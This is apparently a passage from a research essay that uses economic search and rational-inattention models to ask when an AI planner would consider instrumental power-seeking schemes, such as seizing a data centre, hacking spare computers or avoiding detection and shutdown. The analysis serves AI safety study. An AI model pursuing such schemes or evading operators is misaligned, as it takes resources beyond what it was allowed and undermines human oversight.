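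Weitzman's example involves two research projects that might make a product cheaper to manufacture. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less variable, and has a higher average payoff. If the organisation could develop only one project, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But when it can develop one and then decide about the other, starting with omega is worth slightly more (56.3) than starting with alpha (55.9). Allowing for the delays, omega's reservation value is about 58 and alpha's about 56.

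Weitzman traces the result to the upper end of the range of rewards. Pandora can open any box later, so the only reason to open a particular one now is that it may hold a reward big enough to end the search. Making a box's bad outcomes better or worse doesn't change its place in the order, provided they stay below its reservation value. Spreading out the possible rewards while keeping the same average raises the reservation value or leaves it unchanged. Weitzman therefore concludes that low-probability, high-payoff options should be "prime candidates for early investigation", even though they may be less likely to provide the reward Pandora eventually keeps.

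Weitzman was writing about research projects, job offers and shopping, where opening a box means learning something new. To apply his rule to thinking, we have to assume that a planner can be uncertain about questions it already has enough information to answer. The statistician L. J. Savage pointed out the difficulty in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Under the standard theory of probability, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π ought to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize, because the theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know. Savage suspected that a theory allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it.

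### A remote chance of great power

Suppose the long shot is a scheme that might give a planner control of a large data centre, and the sure gain is a little extra computing time. If the planner would gain enough from controlling the data centre, it examines that scheme first under Weitzman's rule and is more likely to leave the modest option unexamined. The everyday version of the deliberation-cost reply suggests the opposite, that a planner would drop unlikely, grandiose ideas first when thinking takes a lot of time or effort.

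The larger the prize, the less likely a scheme can be and still be worth inspecting. A planner that already holds something worth y should inspect a scheme with probability p of yielding g only if p(g − y) is greater than the deliberation cost c. With g = 1, y = 0 and c = 0.05, it ignores any scheme with less than a 5% chance of success. If the prize is worth 100, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. A planner sent to fetch coffee never faces a large g, because its goal limits how much any scheme can be worth. A planner with an open-ended goal such as making money could rationally examine very unlikely routes to power.

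The prize also has to be the scheme's value after accounting for its risks. In a later essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking, Carlsmith breaks the choice into how satisfied the AI is with its best acceptable option, how much it values the power on offer, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes trying and failing. Suppose the planner has a 10% chance of discovering a scheme that works 60% of the time, where success is worth 1 and failure is worth −1. The scheme is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so its expected contribution is only 0.02, and the planner won't look for it if the effort of looking is equivalent to a loss of 0.05. If the scheme were nearly certain to work, its expected contribution would be close to 0.1, and the planner would look.

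Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence has more predictive force for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is compatible with Weitzman's result, which is about the options agents examine rather than the ones they choose. In the example with the 10% long shot, the planner examines the scheme every time and abandons it nine times out of ten, so the abandoned cases don't show that it never thinks about gaining power.

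Examining an option can also be dangerous. A planner that tests a network for weaknesses might alert its operators, who then shut the planner down. Weitzman notes that his discount factor can represent this kind of accident, which wipes out the rewards and ends the search. If opening the long shot's box in the example carries a 10% risk of such an accident, its reservation value falls from 0.5 to about 0.21. The planner would still inspect the long shot before the sure gain, but a planner that already held 0.3 would now leave the box closed. This danger mostly affects planners that investigate by trying things out, and private thought avoids much of it.

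A limit on the number of inspections can reverse the order. In Weitzman's example, an organisation with time for just one project should choose alpha. He says a fixed deadline likewise pushes the best policy towards less risky options. Carlsmith gives the related case of an AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes and may not have time to hack into extra computers and use them. We should therefore expect planners to favour small, reliable instrumental options when they are in a hurry and to look at ambitious ones early when they have plenty of time.

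The most important restriction for instrumental options is that Pandora keeps only one reward. When the planner in the example finds that the long shot is worth 1, it ignores the sure 0.1 because it couldn't use both. But many instrumental gains can be combined, since a planner that has gained a server can also use extra money. If the payoffs simply add up, the planner should inspect every option whose expected gain exceeds its inspection cost, whatever it has already found. The sure 0.1 is then still worth the 0.05 it costs to inspect. Weitzman's stopping rule describes a choice between substitutes, such as three ways of getting the same server, and it would exaggerate how much a planner ignores when the gains accumulate.

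Weitzman's assumption that the boxes are independent is also doubtful here. A planner that discovers one unprotected account has reason to think there are others, so examining one option can raise the reservation values of several more. He expects the best policy to be very complicated in such cases. But Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that simple reservation values remain optimal for a large class of rules for learning about the options during the search.

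### Taking an option without inspecting it

In Weitzman's model, Pandora can't keep the contents of a box she hasn't opened. In the example above, a planner therefore has to incur an inspection cost of 0.05 to get a gain of 0.1 that it already knows is there, and it gives up the gain when inspection costs 0.2. The restriction makes sense for a technology that doesn't exist until someone has developed it, but not for a well-understood option that the planner could use without inspecting it.

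Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, removes the requirement to inspect a box before taking it. Her searcher can stop at any point and take a closed box, saving the inspection cost and accepting whatever is inside. Her example is a student with offers from several schools who can accept one without attending its visit day.

With a single box, the best policy depends on Weitzman's reservation value and on what Doval calls the *backup value*, which is the fallback at which the searcher is indifferent between inspecting the box and taking it without inspection. The searcher takes the box without inspecting it if the fallback is worth less than the backup value, and keeps the fallback without inspecting the box if the fallback is worth more than the reservation value. The searcher inspects only when the fallback lies between the two, because only then is the information likely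 enough to change the choice. With an inspection cost of 0.05, the long shot has a backup value of about 0.056 and a reservation value of 0.5. A planner whose fallback is zero would take it without inspection, because it has nothing to lose if the box is empty.

A sure gain has no such middle range. Inspecting it can't reveal anything, so Doval's searcher never pays to do so and treats the gain as already in hand. The planner in the example therefore starts with a guaranteed 0.1. If inspection costs 0.05, it inspects the long shot and averages 0.14, compared with 0.095 under Weitzman's rule. If inspection costs 0.2, it inspects nothing and still gets 0.1.

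| Inspection cost | Option | Reservation value | Planner that must inspect first | Planner that may take options uninspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% chance of 1 | 0.5 | inspects it first | inspects it, with the sure gain in reserve |
| 0.05 | sure 0.1 | 0.05 | inspects and takes it if the long shot fails | takes it if the long shot fails |
| 0.2 | 10% chance of 1 | −0.1 | ignores it | doesn't inspect it |
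| 0.2 | sure 0.1 | −0.1 | ignores it | takes it |

In the last row, the planner could just as well try the long shot without inspecting it, because that is also worth 0.1 on average. If a failed attempt carried any penalty, the planner would prefer the sure gain. Either way, as with the known gains in the previous section, the high inspection cost doesn't stop the planner from pursuing a gain it already expects. The deliberation-cost reply would be right about a planner that had to re-examine every option before using it, but few planners work that way.

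The freedom to take a box unopened can also change the order of inspection. Suppose Doval's student has offers from two schools, and each visit costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. A's reservation value is 4 and B's is 2.5, so under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first and gets an average payoff of about 2.56. Visiting B first raises the average to about 2.63. If B turns out to be worth 0, the student accepts A unseen, and if B is worth 3, the student visits A to check whether it is worth 5. The student may therefore never visit A, because it is good enough on average to accept unseen.

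Doval shows that with more boxes, the best one to inspect next can depend on what the earlier ones contained, so there may be no fixed order. Weitzman's order remains optimal under some conditions, for example when all boxes cost the same to inspect and differ only in how widely their possible values are spread around the same average. Outside such cases, how much scrutiny an option receives is a poor guide to how likely the planner is to adopt it. A planner might adopt a reliable source of extra computing power without examining it, after examining only less promising alternatives.

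### How many options to keep in view

Pandora searches once, but a planner that does many tasks faces similar options repeatedly, so it can decide in advance which ones to compare. Marketing researchers call these the *consideration set*, the options that a person has any chance of choosing. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) cites evidence from 1978 that knowing a customer's consideration set accounts for 80% of the uncertainty in models of choice. That figure comes from research on shoppers and may differ for other planners.

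Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, explain how large a shopper's consideration set should be. They assume that how much a shopper likes each brand, net of price, varies from one occasion to the next. A larger set is more likely to contain something suitable on the day, but requires more comparing every time. A rational shopper adds a brand as long as the expected improvement in the choice on each occasion outweighs the extra effort of deciding.

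Suppose a planner has options whose usefulness varies independently from task to task and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n options then has an average usefulness of n/(n + 1). Going from one option to two raises this average from 0.5 to 0.67, while going from four to five raises it only from 0.80 to 0.83. If considering each option on every task subtracts 0.04 from the average, the planner should keep four. If it subtracts 0.01, the planner should keep nine. It should then leave out a tenth option, even though that option would be as good as the others on average and the best available on about a tenth of tasks.

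The value an instrumental option adds therefore depends on what is already in the set. If the planner has a dependable way of getting computing power, a second one adds little, even if it would have been well worth considering on its own. A way to get something the planner couldn't otherwise obtain would add much more.

Hauser and Wernerfelt also separate the decisions to evaluate a brand, to add it to the consideration set, and to buy it on a given occasion. Evaluation makes the shopper's estimate of the brand less biased and less uncertain. As Das (2026) summarises their account in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, the shopper evaluates brands in an order that depends on a rough first assessment, and higher decision costs lead to smaller consideration sets. A poor first impression can therefore keep the shopper from ever properly evaluating a good option.

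Separating the decisions complicates the distinction between known and unfound gains. A planner may know from thorough evaluation that an option helps on one task in fifty, without knowing whether today's task is the one. It knows the average gain but hasn't found today's, and may reasonably not check. If the option would help a little on almost every task and do no harm on the rest, the planner could use it every time without comparing options, as Doval's searcher does with a sure gain. Decision costs therefore count most heavily against instrumental options that are occasionally very useful and otherwise useless or harmful.

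### Options that are not on the list

All these models start from a given list of options. Weitzman's Pandora can see every box, and knows the cost of opening it and the odds of each reward. Doval makes the same assumption, and Hauser and Wernerfelt's shopper knows enough about each brand to form a first impression. Weitzman notes that his model leaves out new opportunities that appear during the search.

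Models in which attention is partly random also assume a fixed list of options. In *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2019), an agent chooses the best of the options it happens to notice, and may notice different ones on different occasions. This describes well how an agent can overlook an option on the list. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that, without some restriction on how attention works, any choice is compatible with an agent that noticed only the option it took. An observer who sees an AI system pass up a chance to gain resources can't tell from that choice alone whether the system rejected the option or never considered it.

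The search models cover both of Carlsmith's kinds of unconsidered plan, those the agent would have rejected and those it would have chosen, as long as the plan is on the list. Suppose a planner holds something worth 0.6 and leaves the long shot, with its reservation value of 0.5, unexamined. The long shot has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 1, in which case the planner would have switched to it. Otherwise it is worth nothing, and the planner would have rejected it. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on an AI overlooking plans that it would have chosen, because safety then depends on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes. The planner in this example has made no mistake, though, because examining the option would have improved its result by only 0.04 on average, less than the search cost of 0.05. That narrow difference is what protects anyone the plan would have harmed,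 and a planner holding 0.4 instead of 0.6 would have looked.

The models don't cover plans the planner never thought of. Carlsmith's sociopath could profitably rob his neighbour, but the idea has never occurred to him, so he has no reservation value for it, rather than a low one. One could give him an extra box labelled "try to think of something new", which he could open by spending time on it. But to decide whether to open it, he would have to estimate how good his new ideas are likely to be, and that depends on how ideas come to him.

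## When rational inattention drops an option altogether

In Weitzman's and Doval's models, a planner that inspects an option incurs the full inspection cost and learns exactly what the option is worth. Thinking rarely works this way, because a planner can make a rough estimate, learn only that a scheme is probably hopeless, and stop. *Rational inattention* is the economic theory of agents that choose what to learn, and how precisely, when information is costly. It gives an exact condition under which an agent never picks an option, whatever the facts turn out to be. We can use that condition to check whether a sensible planner would never pick small instrumental gains.

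### Buying information by the unit

Christopher Sims, the economist who pioneered the theory, took his measure of information from the mathematician Claude Shannon. It rests on *entropy*, which measures how uncertain someone is. If the possible states of the world have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 for someone who is certain, 0.69 for a fair coin toss and 1.39 for four equally likely possibilities. Learning something lowers it on average, and the *mutual information* between the state of the world and what the agent observes is the size of that average fall:

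I = H(beliefs before) − E[H(beliefs after)].

The agent pays λI. The *information cost* λ is the price of one unit of information, in the same currency as the payoffs.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, explain the measure in terms of yes-or-no questions. If each question has a fixed cost, the total cost is proportional to the fall in entropy. Finding out the result of a coin toss takes one question and telling four equally likely possibilities apart takes two, which is why 1.39 is twice 0.69. The agent can ask any questions it likes, so it can study one option in detail and ignore the rest, or accept an unreliable answer at a lower cost. Only the ratio of payoffs to λ affects its behavior, so multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by ten.

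Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy produces choices that look partly random. When the options' true payoffs are v₁ to v_N, the agent picks option i with probability

P(i | v) = P(i)·e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P(j)·e^(v_j/λ).

P(i) is the overall probability of picking option i, averaged over everything that might be true, and it depends on what the agent believed before it started learning. The exponential terms shift the choice towards options that have high value in the actual circumstances, and the shift is stronger when information is easier to get. If P(i) is zero, the numerator is zero however large v_i is, so the agent never picks the option, even when it would have been by far the best.

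The rule doesn't determine which options have P(i) = 0. An agent that always takes the same option satisfies the rule, however bad that option is, because it has P = 1 and all the others have P = 0.

### The condition for never choosing an option

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, supply the missing condition. For each option a, calculate

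S(a) = Σ_ω q(ω)·e^(u(a, ω)/λ) / W(ω), with W(ω) = Σ_b P(b)·e^(u(b, ω)/λ).

Here ω is a possible state of the world, q(ω) is the agent's prior probability of that state, and u(a, ω) is the utility of option a in it. W(ω) measures how well the agent's present mix of choices does in that state, weighting each option b by how often the agent picks it. The ratio is therefore large in states where a would do well and the present mix does badly, and S(a) is its average over all states. At the best strategy, S equals 1 for every option the agent sometimes picks and is at most 1 for every option it never picks.

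Caplin, Dean and Leahy's 2016 draft of the paper turns this into a test for new options. The first step is to solve the agent's problem without the new option, and the second is to calculate S for that option. The option enters the consideration set if S is greater than 1 and stays out otherwise.

Suppose a planner's default plan pays 0. An instrumental option, such as moving the work to a spare server, would gain 1 with probability 0.1 and lose 0.5 otherwise, so its expected gain is −0.35. With only the default in use, W = e⁰ = 1 in every state, and the option enters when

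0.1·e^(1/λ) + 0.9·e^(−0.5/λ) > 1.

At λ = 1, the left side is 0.82 and the planner never takes the option. The left side exceeds 1 when λ falls below about 0.54. The table shows the planner's behavior from there.

| Information cost (λ) | Entry test (S) | Takes the option when it would help | Takes the option when it would hurt | Average gain after information costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.92 | never | never | 0 |
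| 0.5 | 1.07 | 11.5% | 0.6% | 0.0003 |
| 0.3 | 2.97 | 73% | 1.8% | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 14.9 | 94% | 0.9% | 0.038 |

Just below the threshold, the planner still misses most of the cases in which the server would have helped, and considering the option barely improves its results. It therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring the option when λ is near 0.54. With free information, the planner would gain 0.1 on average.

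A planner that can inspect the server imprecisely will also consider it at higher values of λ. The entropy of a 10% chance is 0.33, so finding out for certain whether the server would help has an information cost of 0.33λ. The average gain is 0.1, so a full inspection is worthwhile only when λ is below about 0.31. At λ = 0.4, a planner restricted to full inspections would ignore the server, whereas one that can get a less reliable answer at a lower information cost would consider it.

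The condition also depends on when an option pays off. Suppose the current plan pays 1 on nine tasks out of ten and 0 on the tenth, when it fails. A backup pays 1 whenever the plan fails and 0.5 otherwise. Relative to the plan, the backup gains 1 with probability 0.1 and loses 0.5 otherwise, as the server does, so it enters when λ falls below 0.54. A second scheme has the same payoffs with the same odds, but they are independent of the plan's failures, so it enters only when λ falls below about 0.30. Caplin and his co-authors call this a hedging motive. It favours some of the instrumental options that worry people most, since spare resources and protection against interruption tend to be useful just when the main plan goes wrong.

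For the same reason, an option's own payoffs are not enough to determine whether an agent will consider it. If the payoffs are independent of one another, options rank by the average of e^(u/λ), and the agent considers those above a cut-off. Like Weitzman's reservation value, this ranking favours options with a small chance of a high payoff. Caplin and colleagues conclude that in more complex cases, one can identify the consideration set only by looking at all the options together.

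The options that drop out need not be ones with small gains. In an example from the 2016 draft, one of ten options is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. The most promising option has about a 22% chance of being the good one, and each of the others is four-fifths as likely as the one before. At λ = 1, the agent considers the first three options and learns nothing about the other seven, even though there is a 45% chance that the good one is among them. The fourth option, with a chance of 11.5%, falls just short of being considered.

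### Gains the planner already expects

Now suppose that the planner expects the instrumental option to help, however slightly, so that its average payoff E[u] is above the default's payoff of 0. The exponential function is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

S = E[e^(u/λ)] ≥ e^(E[u]/λ) > 1.

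The last step holds for every positive λ, because e raised to any positive power is greater than 1. The option therefore enters the consideration set however hard it is to acquire information and however small the expected gain.

The conclusion doesn't depend on Shannon's measure. A planner that never takes the option gets at most 0, minus its information cost. A planner that learns nothing and takes the option gets E[u], which is more. So never taking the option cannot be the best strategy under any information cost function that assigns zero cost to learning nothing.

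As in the earlier metareasoning example, a heavy penalty on checking can make the planner *more* likely to take an uncertain gain. If the server gains 1 with probability 0.4 and loses 0.5 otherwise, its average gain is 0.1. When λ is above about 2.6, the planner uses the server on every task without checking. Below that, it starts to check and sometimes stays with the default.

The deliberation-cost reply therefore requires more than a small instrumental gain. The planner must expect the option to do worse than the default if chosen without investigation, and learning when the option would do better must not be worth the information cost. Many instrumental schemes probably meet both requirements. A planner that tried to take over an unfamiliar machine during an errand would usually waste its time or alarm somebody. But using a budget that its owner has already approved, or saving its work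 to a second disk, has a positive expected gain from the start, so information costs give the planner no reason to pass it up.

This guarantee assumes that the option competes only with the default. Caplin and his co-authors describe an agent that can have 5.5 for certain, or choose one of five risky options that pay 10 or 0 with equal probability. The safe option has the highest expected payoff, and at λ = 30 the agent always takes it. At λ = 20 it uses the risky options as well. But at λ = 2 it considers only the risky ones, because it can learn enough to find one that probably pays 10, and recognizing the rare occasions when all five pay 0 would take too much information. At λ = 1 it can recognize those occasions, so it uses the safe option again as a fallback. A planner could likewise drop a dependable small gain because it has several better prospects to investigate.

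The planner would have no such reason if it could take the gain along with its other option. Suppose a guaranteed gain adds to the payoff of whatever else the planner does. Then every plan pays more in every state with the gain than without it. Matějka and McKay show that an agent never picks an option if another pays more in every state, so the planner always takes the gain, whatever the value of λ.

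### When using a belief also costs something

So far, we have assumed that a planner can act on its beliefs without effort. Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, drops that assumption. He considers a person making a decision to which thousands of factors are relevant in principle, including his income, interest rates in Hungary and the state of the Amazonian forest. For each factor, the person chooses a level of attention m between 0 and 1, then acts as if the factor had departed from its usual value by only m times the true amount. At m = 0 he ignores the factor and assumes its usual value.

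Attention costs κm^α, where κ sets the price. With α = 0, any attention at all costs a fixed κ. With α = 1, the cost rises in proportion to attention. A 2011 draft by Gabaix combines such a proportional cost with a quadratic benefit, which leads to a threshold. Let s be the typical adjustment that a factor calls for. Neglecting a share 1 − m of it loses ½s²(1 − m)², and adding κm and minimizing the total gives

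m = 1 − κ/s², or 0 if s² is no greater than κ.

If κ = 0.05, a factor with s = 0.5 gets 80% attention and a factor with s = 0.2 gets none.

In Gabaix's model, a shopper can see a price tag and still act on the price he is used to. Similarly, a planner could read in the morning that the spare server is free today and still plan as though it were busy, as it usually is. The previous section's argument fails here because the planner chooses using a simplified picture that leaves out the gain. Unlike Shannon's measure, Gabaix's model therefore gives the deliberation-cost reply a reason for planners to neglect small gains they have already learned about.

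How much this helps depends on what the planner assumes by default. If its default assumptions already include the server, it will keep using it and neglect small reasons to stop. The quadratic benefit also fits choices about how much of something to use better than yes-or-no choices. A planner choosing an amount loses little by ignoring a minor factor, because it is already close to the best amount. Ignoring a factor with s = 0.2 loses only 0.02, but ignoring a yes-or-no option with a net gain of 0.2 loses the whole 0.2. If thinking about that option reduces the planner's payoff by a fixed 0.05, the planner should still consider it.

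Gabaix prefers proportional costs partly because fixed costs make the planner's problem very hard. With a fixed cost for each of n factors, there are 2^n ways to distribute attention, which is over a billion when n is 30. A planner that chose its thresholds perfectly would need to compare these, so it would face the same regress as in metareasoning.

Other assumptions about information costs change how much neglect to expect, but they don't give the planner a reason to overlook a positive expected gain. In Sims's 2003 version, the agent has a fixed capacity for information, and λ becomes a shadow price, the value of the last unit of capacity in its best alternative use. An agent with spare capacity has a shadow price of zero and picks the best option in every state. Bostrom's agent with 32 finished paperclips and nothing else to think about would have spare capacity. *Discrete Choice and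 Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information costs lead to choice rules other than Matějka and McKay's, so the threshold of 0.54 is specific to Shannon's measure.

### Options that are costly to identify

Matějka and McKay's agent knows what all its options are and is unsure only of their value, so a "never chosen" option in their model is one the agent knows about but doesn't pick. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) separates two kinds of learning that the standard theory treats as one. Someone buying health insurance may not know what each plan covers or which illnesses to expect. Clearer descriptions of the plans would reduce the first uncertainty but not the second.

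Engh's agent faces a row of labels, like the doors in the Monty Hall puzzle, and doesn't know which label hides which option. Each option x has an *exposure* φ(x), the share of labels that carry it, or more loosely how often the agent would run into it without looking for anything in particular. Picking some options more or less often than their exposure costs ηλ per unit of information, and matching the choice to the circumstances costs λ per unit. In circumstances θ, the agent picks x with a probability proportional to

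φ(x)^η · P(x)^(1−η) · e^(u(x, θ)/λ).

With η = 0 this is Matějka and McKay's rule. With any higher η, every option that has some exposure keeps a positive probability, even if it is worse than some other option in all circumstances. In Engh's explanation, the agent chooses a bad option by accident, because it picks a label without being sure what is behind it, and eliminating every such accident would take too much information.

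The server discussed earlier gains 1 with probability 0.1 and loses 0.5 otherwise, and the standard model rules it out at λ = 1. If η = 1 and the server makes up 1% of what the planner comes across, the planner uses it on about 2.7% of the tasks where it would help and 0.6% of those where it would hurt. So when options are hard to identify, the planner still uses the server occasionally, at a rate that depends heavily on the mix of options it comes across, rather than neglecting it completely as the deliberation-cost reply describes.

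An option with no exposure can't be chosen, however large the gain. Engh compares the agent's selection to a filter, which can discard particles but can't produce a type that was never in the mixture. This is closer than the search models are to Carlsmith's sociopath, to whom the robbery never occurs. The protection doesn't depend on the stakes, so it would hold even if the gain were very large, but it would end as soon as something exposed him to the idea.

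### What people do in experiments

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) tested the theory in the laboratory. The 2018 version of the paper describes the design most clearly. Participants saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. They had no time limit and paid nothing to look, so anyone who found counting effortless would have chosen correctly every time, but participants generally didn't.

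The researchers first checked whether people adjust their attention at all, and found that adding an option could make participants more likely to choose one that was already available. This can't happen if the amount of noise in what people see is fixed. It can happen if the new option makes it worthwhile to find out how many balls are red, and participants then learn that an old option is best. A planner could similarly ignore a scheme until some other decision gives it a reason to check the facts on which the scheme depends.

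In another experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a correct choice. For 81% of participants, they found no significant violation of the conditions that any theory of optimal attention must satisfy, whatever its cost function. They describe this test as undemanding. Shannon's cost, which is based on mutual information, fitted the data less well, because participants responded less to higher rewards than it predicts. Participants also found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, even when the payoffs gave them equal reason to do both, and Shannon's cost doesn't predict that difference. The cost functions that fitted best allowed a more flexible response to incentives and made some states harder to distinguish than others.

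These results support the idea that people ration attention according to how much effort it takes, but they are also evidence against relying heavily on any particular threshold. If planners behave like these participants, the jump in the table from 11.5% to 94% as λ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 is probably too steep.

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, looked more directly at options that people leave out. They collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants had to solve a simple mental puzzle to understand each option, and the researchers used three levels of difficulty while keeping the options the same. They estimate that incomplete consideration led 24.07% of people to choose suboptimally at the hardest level, 17.34% at the middle level and 3.76%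 at the easiest. The data were compatible with preferences staying the same while the set of options people considered changed. So higher consideration costs did keep people from considering options they would have wanted, as the reply requires, and lower costs removed most of this effect.

Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, finds a similar pattern among Mechanical Turk workers deciding whether to accept jobs. Information costs were close to zero when the job description specified both the type and amount of work. According to the fitted model, the average probability of taking a job would rise from 2.62% to 8.90% if information costs halved, and to 12.87% with full information. Halving them would recover about three-fifths of the jobs that workers passed up because of information costs. But the model assumes rational inattention, so these estimates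 show what the theory implies for these workers and don't test it independently.

People may also misjudge how much effort attention takes. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) offered participants the chance to pay for an easier task. Participants were willing to pay more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged that effort correctly. Practice and feedback did not reliably correct the error. A planner that made the same error would misjudge when further thinking was worthwhile, and would sometimes miss gains worth finding.

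### A planner that already has the facts

Rational inattention models an agent that lacks information, but many planners have the information and lack only the conclusions that follow from it. In the example of the billion-dollar cheque hidden in the tax law, suppose the planner has all ten thousand pages in memory, along with all the facts about its own case. The answer follows from what it has, so by Shannon's measure it has no uncertainty left to reduce. The mutual information is zero, and so is the information cost, at any λ. Taken literally, the theory predicts that the planner already knows about the cheque. Savage raised the same difficulty with the digits of π.

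One way round this is to treat the unknown conclusion as an unknown fact and each stretch of reasoning as an observation. Matějka and McKay intend their cost to cover processing information as well as acquiring it. But the number of yes-or-no questions is then a poor guide to the work involved. "Does this program contain a security flaw?" is a single question, worth at most 0.69 units, whether the program has ten lines or ten million. In the theory, the planner can also get a small part of the answer for a small part of the work. Reasoning may not allow this, as with the emergency manager whose first weather simulation was worthless without a second.

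Dean and Neligh's participants were in much the same position as this planner. They could see the balls on the screen and lacked only the result of counting them, so the experiments are useful evidence about the cost of inference. The general idea that people weigh the benefit of attention against some cost held up fairly well, but the specific assumption about the cost per unit of entropy did not.

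Chess offers a larger test, since both players can see the whole position. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online moves to compare how much thinking longer improves a move with the loss of time for later moves. Highly skilled players balanced the two, but less skilled players spent too long on their moves, and having less time led to departures from the optimum. Step 3 of the deliberation-cost reply, in which a planner considers an option only when the expected improvement exceeds the deliberation cost, therefore looks like a skill that only some planners have. A planner who made the weaker players' mistake would be short of time for whatever came later, including any instrumental option.

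The argument that a planner never ignores an option with a positive expected gain doesn't rely on mutual information, so it still applies to a planner that must use compute for inference. But the planner must have formed that expectation by the time it chooses. A planner with the whole tax code in memory may have formed no expectation about the cheque, or may assume from experience that claims like this yield nothing. It then hasn't found the gain, even though it has every fact needed to establish it, and whether it ever finds the gain depends on how much compute it takes to work through the pages.

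## What changes when planning gets cheaper

On the £3 errand, a trick worth 30p did not justify a minute of planning at 50p. If planning costs 5p a minute, the planner should look for the same 30p trick. Anyone who relies on the deliberation-cost reply therefore has to say how quickly such options become worth considering as the cost of planning falls.

### How far the threshold moves

Suppose considering an option takes k units of compute at a price of r per unit, in the same currency as the payoff. Deliberation then costs rk, so the smallest expected improvement that justifies considering the option falls in proportion to r. If a planner ignored options with less than a 5% chance of success, a tenfold fall in r would lower that cutoff to 0.5%.

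The planner's reach grows more slowly when its beliefs about an option follow a bell curve. The table assumes that the curve has a standard deviation of 1 and that the planner expects the options to make things worse.

| Expected net gain | Chance that the option helps | Highest deliberation cost at which it is worth considering |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.0085 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.00038 |
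| −4 | 0.003% | 0.000007 |

A tenfold fall in price takes the planner from the first row to the second. Reaching the third takes a further 22-fold fall, and reaching the fourth another 53-fold fall. So a planner that confidently expects little from a scheme could keep ignoring it through very large price falls. This protection depends on the planner's beliefs having the thin tails of a bell curve. If the planner sees even a small chance that the scheme would bring an enormous gain, the proportional rule for long shots is the better guide.

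### When the planner cannot buy more compute

A price per unit makes sense for a planner that can buy as much compute as it likes. Many planners have a fixed allowance instead, so considering an instrumental option means giving up the value that compute would have added elsewhere in the same plan. If f(x) is the value of the main plan when it gets x units of compute, and B is the allowance, diverting one unit lowers that value by about f′(B), the slope of f at B.

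The table shows how this cost changes as the allowance grows from 100 to 10,000 units, for three ways the main plan might improve with compute.

| Value of the main plan, f(x) | Cost of diverting one unit, B = 100 | Cost of diverting one unit, B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01x | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2√x | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| ln x | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

In every row, a planner with 100 units of thought ignores an option that is worth 0.002 and needs one unit to consider. With 10,000 units, it considers the option if the main plan has run into diminishing returns, as in the lower two rows, but still ignores it if the main plan improves steadily. A system that answers customers' messages might be in the steady case, because with a hundred times the compute it can answer a hundred times as many messages, as long as they keep arriving. A program looking for the best move in one chess position runs out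 of useful things to check much sooner.

A planner with a fixed compute allowance becomes more attentive to small gains only when its other uses for compute become less valuable. A fall in the market price of compute does not by itself have this effect.

### Two more tests

Bostrom's example of an agent that has made 32 paperclips can show how much more the agent would check its work if compute were cheaper. Suppose each test runs software on photographs of the paperclips, so it uses only compute. The agent starts with a 1% doubt that it has succeeded, each test removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, and success is worth 1. The nth test then adds 0.009 × 10^−(n−1) to the expected payoff.

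| Test | Doubt before the test | Gain from the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

If each test costs 10⁻⁵, three tests are worth running and a fourth is not. At 10⁻⁷, five are worth running. Cutting the cost a hundredfold therefore adds only two tests, and the total cost of testing falls from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The agent would run a hundred tests only if the cost of each fell to about 10⁻¹⁰¹, so at any cost a real machine is likely to face, it stops after a modest number of tests.

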